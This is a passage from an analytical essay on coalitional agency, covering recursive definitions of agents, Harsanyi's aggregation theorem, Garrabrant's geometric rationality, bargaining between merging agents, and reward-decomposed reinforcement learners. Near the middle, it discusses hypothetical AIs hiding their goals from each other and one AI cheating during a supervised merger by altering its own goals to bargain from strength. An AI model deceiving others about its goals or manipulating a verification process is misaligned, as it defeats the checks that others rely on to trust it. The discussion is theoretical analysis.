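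But subagents then no longer define agency. Whether something counts as an agent at each level depends on the belief-and-goal account, which the coalitional definition was meant to replace. So the factual claim that every agent has subagents can hold even if the series is endless, because it relies on the older meaning of "agent", which the coalitional definition can't use.

The worry about endless decomposition would also disappear if parts depended on wholes, rather than wholes on parts. Metaphysicians who object to chains of dependence with no starting point accept the endless series that begins with Socrates, then the set whose only member is Socrates, then the set whose only member is that set, and so on, because everything later in the series depends on Socrates. Schaffer later used this reasoning to argue that parts do depend on wholes, since there is certainly a largest thing but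 there may be no smallest.

Companies sometimes grow this way, as when the owner of the furniture company sets up a finance department, which sets up a payroll team, and each new group gets its authority from the one above. In a comment on *Coalitional agency*, Ngo says Garrabrant convinced him that he had been assuming large agents form when smaller ones merge, though they might also create new subagents for themselves. But an agent that creates its subagents must already be an agent, so this account also abandons the definition.

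### Decisions that could never begin

A regress is clearly a problem when each step can't start until another has finished. Ryle used one against the doctrine that an act is intelligent only if the person first thinks intelligently about how to do it. On that doctrine, a chess player who makes a clever move must first have considered a maxim such as "protect the king". But people can consider maxims cleverly or stupidly, so the player must first have thought cleverly about how to consider this one, and so on. Ryle concluded that if the doctrine were true, no intelligent act could begin.

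Subagents don't have to come into existence one after another, so their existence alone doesn't lead to Ryle's problem. Cameron suspects that people who object to endless dependence are often thinking of cases like Ryle's, because calling the parts "prior" to the whole makes it sound as though somebody must build them first.

But coalitions have to make decisions, and decisions take time. In Ngo's design, the company can't award the right to launch the chair until the sales department has bid for it. If the sales department is a coalition that sets its bid by an auction among its teams, it must wait for their bids, and each team must wait for an auction of its own. If every auction takes at least a hundredth of a second, a company with 93 levels needs at least about a second to decide, and a company with endless levels can never decide.

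One could avoid the delay by making the auctions faster at each level. Cameron mentions a similar trick for acts of creation. If the first step takes a minute and each later step takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many steps fit into two minutes. But nobody has found a brain process that can run in an arbitrarily short time.

It would be more sensible to let some parts act without consulting anyone. A department could decide how much to bid by applying a policy agreed years ago, without holding a meeting. A coalitional theory most clearly needs a stopping point here, because Ngo proposes an account of how agents reach decisions as well as what they contain. A cup-picker that compares two grips and acts would stop the regress, as would a reflex that makes no comparison.

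### Treating the definition as an equation

One can make Priest's two answers precise for agents by applying standard results about definitions that refer to themselves. These are a theorem by Bronisław Knaster and Alfred Tarski, and Peter Aczel's work on inductive definitions and on sets whose members have members without end. The derivation that follows doesn't come from anyone in this dispute.

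Let X be any collection of systems. Define F(X) as the collection of all systems that divide into two or more cooperating proper parts, every one of which is in X. For now, take it as settled which systems cooperate. If "agent" means "cooperating subagents", then the collection of all agents, A, must satisfy

A = F(A)

A solution to this equation is a fixed point of F, because F returns it unchanged. The definition works only if the equation has exactly one solution and that solution contains the things people want to call agents.

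The small furniture company shows what happens when the parts run out. It has seven systems: the company, two people and four modules. Suppose that the two people cooperate, and so do the modules inside each person. Start by guessing that all seven are agents and apply F repeatedly:

- F(all seven) = the company and the two people, because the modules have no parts
- F(the company and the two people) = the company, because the people divide only into modules, which are no longer in the collection
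- F(the company) = nothing, because the people are no longer in the collection
- F(nothing) = nothing

The collection shrinks from seven to three to one to none, and then stays empty. In any world where decomposition terminates, the empty collection is the only solution, because any member of a solution would have a part in the solution, which would have a smaller part in the solution, and so on without end. In such a world, the coalitional definition is precise, but nothing qualifies as an agent under it.

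Now suppose that decomposition need not terminate. The company divides into sales and finance, each department divides into two cooperating halves, and each half divides again for ever. The equation now has at least four solutions:

- Nothing is an agent.
- Sales and all of its parts are agents, and nothing else is.
- Finance and all of its parts are agents, and nothing else is.
- Everything is an agent, including the company.

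Each solution is consistent. In the second, the company is not an agent because any way of dividing it includes a piece of finance, and no piece of finance is an agent. Examining the company more closely can't show which solution is right, because sales and finance have exactly the same structure and two of the solutions treat them differently. There are many more solutions, in which the agents occupy only a quarter or an eighth of one department.

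Adding systems to X can never remove a system from F(X), so the Knaster–Tarski theorem guarantees that the equation X = F(X) has a smallest solution and a largest one. A theorist can therefore pick out one solution by starting the definition with "the smallest collection such that ..." or "the largest collection such that ...".

The smallest solution is always empty, so it is no use here. The largest contains every system that can be divided endlessly into cooperating parts. This class is definite, and someone who takes "every agent has subagents" literally could adopt it, but its membership is odd. It excludes an ordinary chess engine, whatever the engine's beliefs and aims, because the engine has a finite number of components, and it would include a puddle if water were endlessly divisible and neighbouring drops counted as cooperating.

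Mathematicians made a similar choice about sets. In the usual theory, any chain from a set to one of its members, then to one of that member's members, and so on, must end. Aczel studied a theory in which such chains can go on forever, and in which there is a set whose only member is itself. He showed that this theory is consistent if the usual one is, but he had to add an axiom to settle which of these sets exist and when two of them are the same. Endless decomposition is also coherent for agents, but it too needs an extra rule, which nobody has proposed.

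### What a base case adds

A base case changes the equation. Let B be the systems that count as agents without having to consist of agents. The definition becomes

A = B ∪ F(A)

where ∪ means "together with". An agent is now either in the base case or a coalition of agents.

Each choice of B determines exactly which systems are agents. If B contains the four modules in the small company, both people are agents because each divides into two cooperating modules, and the company is an agent because it divides into the two people, so all seven systems are agents. If B contains only the saleswoman's two modules, she is an agent, but the accountant and the company are not.

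To prove this for any world in which decomposition terminates, suppose that two different collections both solve the equation. Then some system belongs to one and not the other. Because every chain of parts ends, there is such a system *d* with no other such system inside it. *d* can't be in B, because then it would belong to both collections. So it belongs to each collection exactly when it divides into cooperating parts from that collection. But the two collections contain the same parts of *d*, so *d* must belong to both or to neither, which is a contradiction. The equation therefore has at most one solution, and the Knaster–Tarski theorem guarantees at least one.

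This proof requires every chain of decomposition to end, and a base case doesn't guarantee that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Metaphysical Foundationalism and the Well-Foundedness of Grounding* gives an example of a world where everything ultimately depends on one fundamental thing, but only through an endless series of intermediate things.

A definition of agency with a base case can fail to settle whether a system is an agent, even when everything in the system contains a base-case agent. Suppose a firm has infinitely many clerks, each an agent by the base case. The firm divides into the first clerk and the remaining staff, who divide into the second clerk and the remaining staff, and so on. If the only systems are the clerks, the firm and these groups of remaining staff, and a division can have only finitely many parts, then every way of dividing the firm leaves an infinite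 group. The definition is satisfied if the firm and all the infinite groups are agents, and also if none of them are.

The four possibilities are:

| | Decomposition terminates | Decomposition need not terminate |
|---|---|---|
| No base case | One solution, with no agents | The empty solution, and possibly others |
| Base case | One solution, which contains B | At least one solution, and possibly several |

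Wyeth doubts that the definition "uniquely" points at anything like agency without a base case, but uniqueness depends on whether decomposition terminates. If it does, only one set of agents fits the definition even without a base case. That set is empty, so a base case is still needed for anything to count as an agent. If decomposition doesn't terminate, adding a base case may leave the definition as ambiguous as before, unless the theorist also specifies the smallest set that fits.

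The proof also holds whether the members of B are cup-pickers, thermostats, switches or whole people. So the regress doesn't support the claim that the definition works only with expected utility maximisers as the base case. Maximisers may still be the best choice, as Wyeth suspects, but the reasons have to come from what agents are like.

B also doesn't have to be small or simple. A theorist could include Wyeth's chess engine by putting the whole engine in B. If coalitions of agents are always agents, B could even contain every agent and the equation would still hold, but the coalitional half of the definition would then add nothing. To avoid this, a defender needs some reason for choosing B other than to include the agents that the rest of the definition missed.

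All of this assumes that a system's agency depends only on its parts. If it also depends on the larger systems it belongs to, there may be no consistent way to decide what is an agent. Suppose that a company counts as an agent unless it belongs to a larger agent, and that a trade association counts as an agent if and only if its two member companies do. If the companies are agents, the association is an agent, so the companies aren't. If the companies aren't agents, the association isn't either, so they belong to no larger agent and must be agents. A scale-free theorist who wants to exclude parts because of the wholes they belong to has to check that the rule doesn't lead to this kind of contradiction.

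### Atoms, molecules and the word "cooperating"

Wyeth asks whether all materials would count as agents, since they consist of cooperating molecules, which consist of cooperating atoms. He raises this as a problem for a definition without a base case, but atoms are an obvious base case in his example. A definition can have a base case and a unique solution and still give absurd results.

Let B be the collection of all atoms, ignoring anything smaller. Decomposition terminates, so there is exactly one solution, and its contents depend entirely on when parts cooperate. Suppose that parts cooperate whenever they hold together. Two hydrogen atoms and an oxygen atom form a water molecule, so the molecule is an agent. Water molecules attract one another, so a drop of water is an agent. Cups, tables and chairs are agents for similar reasons. This is as bad as counting a rock as an agent because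 it perfectly maximises a suitably chosen utility function.

Suppose instead that parts cooperate only if they act together while keeping their own aims, as members of a coalition do. Atoms have no aims, so they can't cooperate to form larger agents. The only solution is then the collection of atoms, which are agents by the base case, and no person or company counts as an agent.

A better base case removes the second absurdity but not the first. If B contains people and holding together is enough for cooperation, then two enemies whom the police have handcuffed to each other form an agent. If cooperation requires shared action and separate aims, the handcuffed enemies don't qualify, but the furniture company does. So even with the same people in the base case, which groups count as agents depends on what "cooperating" means.

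The stricter reading creates a new difficulty because it refers to aims. To find out whether the sales and finance departments cooperate, one must first know that each has aims, and presumably beliefs about how to achieve them. By the older belief-and-goal account, that would already make them agents. The coalitional definition would still be a claim about how agents fit together, but one would use the older account to tell agents from molecules.

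Biologists have a definition of cooperation that doesn't mention aims. Roughly, one organism cooperates with another if its behavior benefits the other and evolved at least partly because of that benefit. Cells in a body meet this definition, but atoms in a drop of water don't. A company's finance department didn't evolve to help its sales department, so a defender of a scale-free theory would have to broaden the definition to include companies while still excluding the drop of water.

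Ngo's market, auction and vote suggest another definition of "cooperate", in which parts cooperate if they reach decisions through a procedure that each has reason to follow honestly. This excludes water molecules, which can't bid or vote, and the handcuffed enemies, who have agreed to nothing. But it works only if the parts can have reasons, so it again requires something like beliefs and aims at the lowest level where parts bargain. Ngo told Wyeth that the theory needs an answer to the mathematical question of what subagents converge on, and under which conditions, when they bargain over what kind of coalition to form.

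## Whether a coalition of expected utility maximisers is one itself

Ngo rejects the textbook view, based on Harsanyi's theorem, that expected utility maximisers who form a coalition become one larger maximiser. If that view is right, the belief-and-goal account fits an accountant, her department and the company alike, and the coalitions inside them are only a detail of how they work. If it is wrong, Ngo's definition has a different problem, because it would cover maximisers at the bottom and something else at every level above. His theory would then hardly be scale-free and would fail Kulveit's same-type requirement.

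### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi published his theorem in 1955. It concerns lotteries, which offer outcomes with known probabilities, so nobody disagrees about the odds. *Measure of Morality* (2025) gives a modern statement. The main assumptions are:

1. Each member of the group ranks lotteries by expected utility.
2. The group also ranks lotteries by expected utility, using some utility function U.
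3. If every member is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the group (Pareto indifference).
4. If at least one member prefers the first lottery and nobody prefers the second, the group prefers the first (strong Pareto).

It follows that the group's utility is a weighted sum of the members' utilities, with positive weights:

U(*x*) = *w*₁*u*₁(*x*) + … + *w*ₙ*u*ₙ(*x*) + *c*

Suppose the group has two members. Pareto indifference implies that the group's expected utility can depend only on the members' expected utilities, *e*₁ and *e*₂. Tossing a fair coin to choose between two lotteries gives each member the average of the two lotteries' expected utilities. The same is true for the group, because it is also an expected utility maximiser. The function from the members' expected utilities to the group's must therefore preserve averages, so it has the form *w*₁*e*₁ + *w*₂*e*₂ + *c*. Strong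 Pareto makes both weights positive.

The second assumption is the one that matters for Ngo, because the theorem starts from a group that is already a maximiser and so can't prove that a coalition becomes one. It only shows which kind of maximiser a coalition must be if it is to be one and also respect its members' unanimous preferences.

Within those limits, *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) proves that a group which violates the Pareto principle only slightly still uses something close to a weighted sum. Coalitions' weighted sums can also be combined into sums for larger coalitions. *Aggregation of Models, Choices, Beliefs, and Preferences* (2021) considers methods of forming group preferences under which, if two coalitions with no members in common both prefer one lottery to another, their union does too. If there are at least four individuals and their preferences vary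 enough, such a method must give each individual a positive weight that applies in every coalition. A company could then add up its departments' sums, and a trade association could add up its companies' sums, with the same type of object at each level. This would give Kulveit much of what he wants if coalitions really were maximisers.

### One cake

Ngo's counterexample has two maximisers, Alice and Bob, who each want as much cake as possible. Each values a whole cake at 1, half a cake at ½, and so on. Suppose they have one cake between them and form a maximiser that gives Alice's utility a weight *w* and Bob's a weight 1 − *w*. If Alice gets a share *s*, the result is worth

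*w* × *s* + (1 − *w*) × (1 − *s*)

If Alice's utility has weight *w* = 0.6, the weighted sum is 0.4 + 0.2*s*, where *s* is her share of the cake, so the merged agent gives her everything. With *w* = 0.4, it gives Bob everything. With equal weights, every division is worth 0.5, so the merged agent doesn't care who gets the cake. This indifference ends if a baker offers a cake just 1% larger on condition that Alice eats it all. That option is worth 0.505, so the merged agent takes it and Bob gets nothing.

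No choice of weights makes the merged agent care about dividing the cake fairly. One standard method that does is the Nash bargaining solution, named after the mathematician John Nash. It picks the option with the highest product of the two sides' gains over having no deal. Suppose nobody can cut the cake, and Alice gets it with probability *p*. Her expected utility is *p* and Bob's is 1 − *p*, so the product is

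*p*(1 − *p*)

This product is 0 if either Alice or Bob is certain to get the cake, and it peaks at ¼ when *p* = ½. A coalition that ranks options by it therefore prefers a coin toss to giving either of them the cake for certain.

No expected utility maximiser can have both preferences, because its utility for the toss is the average of its utilities for the two results. Having both is easy to confuse with a taste for gambling, which a maximiser can have. If its utility is the square of its money, it would rather toss a coin for $2 than take a certain $1, but it would still rather have a certain $2 than toss the coin.

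The coalition has violated the independence axiom, one of the conditions from which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern derived expected utility. According to the axiom, mixing the same third option into two others, with the same probability, never changes how an agent ranks them:

L ≽ M if and only if *q*L + (1 − *q*)N ≽ *q*M + (1 − *q*)N

Here ≽ means "is at least as good as". The coalition is indifferent between "Alice gets the cake" and "Bob gets the cake", since both have a product of 0. Mixing a 50% chance of "Alice gets the cake" into each leaves the first option unchanged but turns the second into the coin toss, which has a product of ¼. The coalition now prefers the second option, although the axiom requires it to stay indifferent.

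### Garrabrant's couple

Garrabrant rejects the axiom rather than concluding that the coalition is irrational, and in *Coalitional agency* Ngo cites his arguments as a significant influence. Garrabrant's alternative, geometric rationality, takes the expected utility of an option under each of several utility functions and combines the results by a weighted geometric mean. For Alice and Bob with equal weights, that mean is the square root of the product above, so it ranks options the same way. An ordinary maximiser is the special case with only one utility function.

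Garrabrant's example is a married couple, also called Alice and Bob, who are choosing where to spend the rest of their lives. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston, and Bob's preference is the stronger. Bob also has an 80% chance of a job offer in California, which he would love and which Alice likes about as much as Boston. Garrabrant gives no utilities, so suppose California is worth 0.4 to Alice and 1 to Bob, and the other cities are worth the amounts in the first two rows:

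| Plan | Alice | Bob | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.060 |
| Boston | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.120 |
| California if possible, otherwise Atlanta | 0.44 | 0.82 | 0.361 |
| California if possible, otherwise Boston | 0.40 | 0.86 | 0.344 |

If California were not an option, they would choose Boston. With an 80% chance of California, their fallback is Atlanta, because Bob already gains so much from the plan that it is fair for Alice to get her choice if the job falls through. The chance of California has changed how they rank Boston and Atlanta, which violates the independence axiom.

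The usual objection to such preferences is that someone could exploit them. The couple chooses the plan with Atlanta as the fallback, the job falls through, and a trader offers to move them to Boston for a penny. If they now preferred Boston, they would pay for something they could have had for nothing. Garrabrant answers that they would refuse the trade, because they judge the fallback as part of the whole plan, including the worlds in which Bob got his job, and they keep to the plan after learning that he didn't. He adds that they could do this even if they had never discussed the fallback, by asking what they would have agreed to.

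This protects them from the trader, but it relies on Bob being willing to move to Atlanta when all he got in return was a chance at the outcome he wanted, which he lost. A reader pointed out that Bob could go to Boston and compensate Alice instead, which might leave both better off. Garrabrant had deliberately made the decision too big for compensation to work, and he agreed that a couple who could transfer utility freely at a fixed rate should maximise the sum of their utilities.

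Another reader wanted to keep expected utility by describing the outcomes in more detail, so that "Atlanta, after failing to get the job" could have a different utility from "Atlanta". This works for a single decision, but the description has to include more than the failure. With the utilities in the table, the couple prefers Atlanta as the fallback only if the chance of a job offer was above one third, so the utility of living in Atlanta would have to depend on how likely a job in California had been.

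One critic accepted rules like Garrabrant's as ways to make joint decisions, but objected to calling their results the couple's "preferences". On that view, only a weighted sum counts as preferences, and a coalition that uses the product is closer to Kulveit's contract than to an agent. Garrabrant replied by asking why Bob can have preferences if the couple can't. He thinks it also makes sense for one person to treat their own conflicting preferences this way, but he admits that he published the sequence before giving it much theoretical grounding.

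### Merging on the Pareto frontier

Wei Dai raised a similar problem years earlier on SL4, a mailing list about advanced AI. One AI wants at least 60% of the universe turned into paperclips, another wants at least 60% turned into staples, and neither gains anything from less. A successor that maximised the sum of their utilities would pursue whichever goal was slightly easier to achieve, so the other AI would refuse to merge. A reader proposed that the AIs hand over their power, toss a coin they both trust, and build a successor that maximises the winner's utility.

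A commenter on Ngo's March 2025 essay turned this into a general argument that coalitions become maximisers. Two merging AIs should want a deal on the Pareto frontier, because for any deal that falls short of it, some other deal is better for at least one of them and worse for neither. Bargaining determines which point on the frontier they reach, but every point on it corresponds to a maximiser.

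To see why, consider a graph with Alice's expected utility from each deal on one axis and Bob's on the other. They can toss a coin to choose between any two deals, so the deals form a convex region. Through any point on the frontier, we can draw a straight line that touches the region without cutting into it. The line's slope gives the relative weights on Alice's and Bob's utilities, and no deal has a higher weighted sum than the one at that point.

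If Alice and Bob have a single cake that can't be cut, the frontier is a straight line from "Alice gets it" to "Bob gets it". Every point on it ties under equal weights, so Alice and Bob need a coin to decide who gets the cake. The commenter expected a curved frontier for agents with more realistic preferences. Suppose Alice and Bob can cut the cake, and each has a utility equal to the square root of their share. Half a cake is then worth about 0.71 to each, while a coin toss for the whole cake is worth 0.5. A maximiser with equal weights would therefore cut the cake in half and not need a coin.

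A second commenter thought the indifferent maximiser was a good deal even with linear utilities. Suppose one of the two people is slightly cheaper to supply with cakes, and beforehand each is equally likely to be that person. The budget buys 102 cakes for the cheaper person or 100 for the other. Spending it all on the cheaper person gives each an expected 51 cakes, while splitting it evenly gives each an expected 50.5. A maximiser who cares only about the expected number of cakes should therefore prefer spending it all on the cheaper person.

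Ngo agreed with all of this for idealised bargaining, but he thinks it falls apart once the bargaining is even slightly less ideal:

- Each side has a reason to lie about how hard it is to supply.
- Whoever learns that no more cake is coming has a reason to break the deal.
- Outsiders can manipulate the result. If a friend of Alice's sells cheap pies to the coalition on condition that Alice eats them, the coalition will spend some of Bob's money on feeding Alice.

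Ngo also gives the example of a marriage in which each partner makes some of the decisions. If they can't always consult each other, their decisions will sometimes clash, which keeps them off the Pareto frontier. They could reach it by making one partner a dictator who promises to count the other's utility. But once the dictator has power, nothing enforces the promise, and most people would rather put up with some clashes. Democracies accept inefficiency for similar reasons. Ngo concludes that agents who can build a merged agent only out of themselves need a standard of rationality other than Pareto optimality.

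A coalition that maximises a weighted sum will also face choices that neither side foresaw. Alice and Bob might later discover that they value fairness between them, but a merged agent with fixed weights has no way to add that value. If they had instead kept a procedure such as "one cuts, the other chooses", they could also use it to divide pies.

One proposed remedy for broken promises is "secure joint construction", an idea from Tim Freeman. Each AI watches the other's replacement being built to an agreed program, then hands over its resources and shuts down. Ngo accepts that this could work if the program contains an explicit utility function, but the goals would remain hidden if it were a neural network that nobody can interpret. Even when the goals are visible, an AI could cheat by saying that it becomes furious without cake, then making this true during the rebuilding and bargaining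 from a stronger position.

The discussion then turned to whether very intelligent AIs could work out each other's true goals, perhaps from records of their training. Ngo doubted it, since the other side would be equally good at deception. Another commenter replied that AIs that could reliably reveal their workings would choose to, because both sides would gain. The commenter compared this to the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union knowingly left some of each other's spies in place so that the spies could report back when an alarm was false.

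So the disagreement is largely about verification. The Pareto argument is hard to reject if agents can check each other's goals and enforce an agreement. Otherwise, a merged maximiser is still the best deal in theory, but possibly nobody will agree to it. Ngo says that merging depends more on having goals others can read than on being a maximiser. Companies merge fairly easily because shareholder value is a simple goal, and royal marriages could unite countries because a dynasty's interests were simpler than a nation's. One participant worried that this gives other agents a reason to become maximisers before they understand what their utility functions should be.

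### A leader chosen at random

Wyeth thinks a coalition that bargains in Garrabrant's way would be unstable, because its subagents might pick a leader at random. From then on, the coalition would behave as a maximiser of the leader's utility function. Ngo replied that picking a leader at random is "very far from the Pareto frontier".

Ngo is right about the cake with diminishing returns, where a random leader gives each person an expected utility of 0.5 and cutting the cake gives each 0.71. The gap can be larger when people care about different things. Suppose Alice gets 0.9 of her utility from where they go on holiday and 0.1 from what they eat, while Bob's figures are the reverse. A random leader gives each an expected 0.5, but if Alice chooses the holidays and Bob the food, each gets 0.9. But Ngo is wrong about the cake that nobody can cut, because a random leader is then the same as the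 coin toss, which lies on the frontier.

The reply is also in some tension with his doubts about Pareto optimality, although the two are compatible. Alice and Bob can divide up their decisions without trusting a dictator, so procedures that work without trust can still do much better than a random leader. But dictatorship can be inefficient and still common. Ngo concedes that coalitions can collapse into dictatorship, as countries often do, but argues that such countries tend to lose out to the rest. Another commenter thought this advantage might last only from the eighteenth century until AI can do most human work.

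### Members who disagree about the facts

Harsanyi's lotteries have known odds, but sales and finance disagree about the chance of strong demand. Suppose the company can spend some spare money on a showroom, which is worth 1 to sales and 0 to finance, or on a reserve fund, which is worth 0 to sales and 1 to finance. It has two plans:

| Plan | Sales (puts strong demand at 0.8) | Finance (puts it at 0.5) |
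|---|---|---|
| Showroom if demand is strong, reserve if it is weak | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Draw lots: showroom with probability 0.65, otherwise reserve | 0.65 | 0.35 |

Both departments prefer the first plan. Suppose the company is also an expected utility maximiser, with a single probability for strong demand. For choices with known odds, Harsanyi's theorem requires its utility to be a weighted sum of the departments' utilities. With equal weights, the showroom and the reserve are each worth 0.5, so both plans are worth 0.5 whatever probability the company uses, and it is indifferent between them despite the departments' shared preference.

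Unequal weights don't remove the conflict. If sales counts twice as much as finance, we can halve the chance of actually building the showroom in both plans, leaving the money unspent otherwise. The departments still prefer the first plan, and the company is again indifferent. The company can avoid this only by giving one department all the weight, and similar choices then force it to adopt that department's probability as well.

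Teddy Seidenfeld, Joseph Kadane and Mark Schervish proved the general result for two agents in 1989. If the agents differ in both probabilities and utilities, the only maximisers that respect all their shared preferences are copies of one agent or the other. Philippe Mongin reached a similar conclusion for larger groups in 1995. Under these conditions, a coalition can be a maximiser that respects its members' unanimous preferences only if one member is a dictator.

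It is debatable whether the company should respect these shared preferences. Sales likes the first plan because it puts the probability of strong demand above 0.65, and finance likes it because it puts the probability of weak demand above 0.35. They can't both be right, and Mongin later called such agreement "spurious unanimity". By ignoring it, the company could still maximise expected utility with one probability and one weighted sum, but it would need a way to pool the two forecasts.

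Critch keeps the unanimous preferences and gives up the fixed weights. When agents bet their influence in his framework, a Pareto-optimal agreement multiplies each agent's weight by the probability it gave to what actually happened. If sales and finance start with a weight of ½ each, their weights become:

- **Strong demand:** ½ × 0.8 = 0.40 for sales and ½ × 0.5 = 0.25 for finance, so the company builds the showroom
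- **Weak demand:** ½ × 0.2 = 0.10 for sales and ½ × 0.5 = 0.25 for finance, so the company builds up the reserve

This is the plan both departments preferred. But the company no longer keeps its beliefs and goals separate, because news about the chair market changes how much it cares about showrooms, even though neither department's utilities have changed. An observer could restore a single utility function by making a showroom worth more when demand is strong, much as Garrabrant's reader wanted to make Atlanta worth more after a failed job application.

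### Vetoes and contracts

A maximiser can also compare any two options, which some groups can't do. In *Why Subagents?* (2019), the alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that a market of maximisers need not be a maximiser, because its behaviour depends on how wealth is distributed among the traders. He modelled such systems as committees in which every member has a veto. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), he retracted his claim that such a committee has no reason to change.

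In his example, he and his colleague David have to share a pizza. They keep the one they have unless both prefer a replacement:

| Topping | David's utility | John's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |

Two members of a coalition might both prefer pepperoni to mushroom but disagree about how anchovy compares with either. If the coalition treats disagreement as indifference, no utility function can represent its preferences. Anchovy would need the same utility as both mushroom and pepperoni, which would make those two equal, even though both members prefer pepperoni.

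The vetoes can also trap them. John blocks a move from mushroom to anchovy, and David blocks a move from anchovy to pepperoni, so they may never get from mushroom to pepperoni. They could sign a contract to give up these vetoes, but the terms depend on which offers they expect. Suppose they are equally likely to start with mushroom or anchovy and receive at most one offer. If they have anchovy, someone always offers pepperoni. If they have mushroom, someone offers anchovy half the time. Their expected utilities are:

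| Agreement | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | David | John |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep their vetoes | 50% | 50% | 0% | 2.00 | 1.50 |
| Both give up their vetoes | 25% | 25% | 50% | 2.00 | 2.25 |
| John gives up his; David gives up his with probability ½ | 25% | 50% | 25% | 2.25 | 1.75 |

David gains nothing from the second arrangement, so he has no reason to sign. In the third, a random draw decides in advance whether David keeps his veto. This makes pepperoni more likely and mushroom less likely, while anchovy stays as likely as before, so both subagents are better off. Whichever way the draw goes, they can keep signing such contracts until the committee ranks all the toppings. Wentworth concludes that subagents have an incentive to become a single maximiser. He teases economists who think that real markets don't behave like one agent, since anyone who arranged the missing contracts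 could charge for it.

The essay presents this as an intuitive argument that still needs a rigorous version. The argument's utility function ranks only definite outcomes, whereas an expected utility maximiser also ranks lotteries by their expected utility. The argument also assumes that David and John expect the same offers. If they disagree about how often someone will offer pepperoni, there may be no contract that both want, though they might be able to bet on the disagreement.

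In a comment on *Why Not Subagents?*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley objects that the argument considers only one rule for groups with incomplete preferences, a short-sighted veto. Suppose the pair has mushroom and knows it will be offered anchovy and then pepperoni. If they look ahead, they can accept the anchovy to reach the pepperoni, which both prefer to mushroom, without agreeing on how good anchovy is. Avoiding waste therefore doesn't require complete preferences, although a committee that can't predict its offers may still find a contract useful.

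If the members' own preferences are incomplete, Harsanyi's theorem no longer gives a single utility function. Suppose a company's sales department can't decide between two utility functions and its finance department can't decide between three. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) cites a 2015 result by Danan, Gajdos and Tallon, which implies that every utility function the company uses must be a weighted sum of one from each department. The paper adds a second unanimity condition: if every department denies that one option is at least as good as another, the company must deny it too. Provided the departments' preferences are not too opposed, the company then can't ignore any of the six combinations of a sales function with a finance function. The company would be undecided too, so a coalition of agents with incomplete preferences needn't be an expected utility maximiser.

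### Intent in a pair

Kosoy's toy model, which she posted in reply to Jan Kulveit, can be used to test a coalition for intent without assuming that it is a maximiser. In her example of two players who each toss a coin, both players have intent but the pair has none. The general test resembles the picture of the Pareto frontier. Each available decision is a point whose coordinates are the probabilities it gives to the possible outcomes. When nothing else affects the outcome, a decision has intent only if some flat surface touches the set of points only at that decision, and the surface's slope gives the utilities.

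Kosoy's players have three choices each, which gives nine joint decisions. The four without a coin toss are corners of the set and pass the test. The four in which one player tosses lie halfway between two corners, and the one in which both toss lies in the middle, so these five fail. Each player can still have intent in all nine, given suitable beliefs about the other. Kosoy calls the model extremely simplistic but hopes a full theory would show when it is safe to treat a group, or a person with inner conflicts, as a single agent.

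The test's answer for Alice and Bob depends on whether their cake can be cut. Cutting it in half is an outcome of its own, so the pair can intend it. Tossing a coin for an uncuttable cake lies halfway between "Alice gets it" and "Bob gets it", so the pair can't intend that. But if "Alice gets it after a fair toss" counts as a different outcome from "Alice gets it", the toss becomes a corner too, and the pair is a maximiser that values fair procedures. Valuing fair procedures is sensible, but Shah used the same method of describing outcomes in ever finer detail to make a rock count as a maximiser.

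## Evidence on whether capable minds and machines contain subagents

Kosoy's test needs a full list of the choices open to a pair and the outcomes they lead to. Nobody has such a list for a brain or a large neural network, so researchers have to build systems or observe existing ones, then check which description best predicts their behaviour.

Evidence for subagents would be parts with different objectives whose compromise predicts behaviour better than a single goal does, as with the furniture company's cap on spending. Having parts isn't enough, since a washing machine has parts. Comparing the compromise with a single-goal model can mislead if the single-goal model gets less information or less freedom to fit the data. It can also mislead if the compromise only adds up scores with fixed weights, because that sum is itself a single goal.

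### One learner or several

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions lead to reward. Many of these programs learn a Q-value for each action, which estimates the total reward that will follow, with later rewards counting for less. Wyeth argues that the best such programs are not made by combining ten smaller ones. Some researchers have deliberately combined several learners into one program, so the two designs can be compared directly.

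An early success was on the arcade game Ms. Pac-Man, where van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning*, gave every pellet, fruit and ghost its own reward and its own learner. The program added up the learners' Q-values, with some rescaling, and took the action with the highest total. The single-agent comparison was A3C, a standard program that learns from the overall game score. The researchers gave it the same processed picture of the screen, with the objects already separated:

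| Player | Usual start | Random start |
|---|---|---|
| Program with a learner per object | 25,304 | 23,770 |
| A3C with the same processed picture | 2,423 | 589 |
| Best earlier program | 6,673 | 2,251 |
| Human | 15,693 | 15,375 |

The split program easily beat A3C, even though A3C trained on more than five times as many frames. But the researchers had given the split program a lot of knowledge that A3C lacked, such as how many points each object is worth. In a fairer test, on a 10 × 10 grid with five pieces of fruit, the split and unsplit versions had the same network, and the split version still did clearly better.

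It is less clear that the learners were subagents. In Ms. Pac-Man, each one estimated how quickly she would reach a particular place if she moved at random. For any fixed way of moving, the expected total reward is just the sum of the expected rewards from each object:

Q(total) = Q(object 1) + Q(object 2) + … + Q(object *n*)

Before any rescaling, the learners' estimates therefore add up to exactly what a single learner would estimate for random movement. Splitting the reward made the estimates much easier to learn without creating competing plans. Van Seijen and colleagues say one can also view the collection as a single agent with several "heads".

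The sum does change if each learner assumes that it will be in control from the next step onwards. Suppose a program stands where three corridors meet, with a piece of fruit two steps down each, and every step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.9. A learner values its own fruit at 0.9 if the program steps towards it, 0.81 if the program waits, and 0.729 if the program steps into another corridor. The totals are:

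- Step into any corridor: 0.9 + 0.729 + 0.729 = 2.358
- Wait: 0.81 + 0.81 + 0.81 = 2.43

The program faces the same choice after each wait, so it keeps waiting and never eats. A single learner that planned to collect all three pieces would set off at once, because its plan is worth about 1.88 now and 1.69 after a wait. The waiting can be predicted from the parts' separate goals but not from the goal of eating fruit. This is the right sort of evidence, but it comes from a compromise that makes the program perform worse, and none of the learners can act to improve its own position.

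Van Seijen and colleagues found a milder conflict. When only a few pellets remained, the learners for avoiding ghosts outweighed the learners for collecting pellets, and the program had difficulty finishing levels. The researchers solved this by changing the scale of the scores, whereas in a coalition the pellet learners would have had to address the problem themselves.

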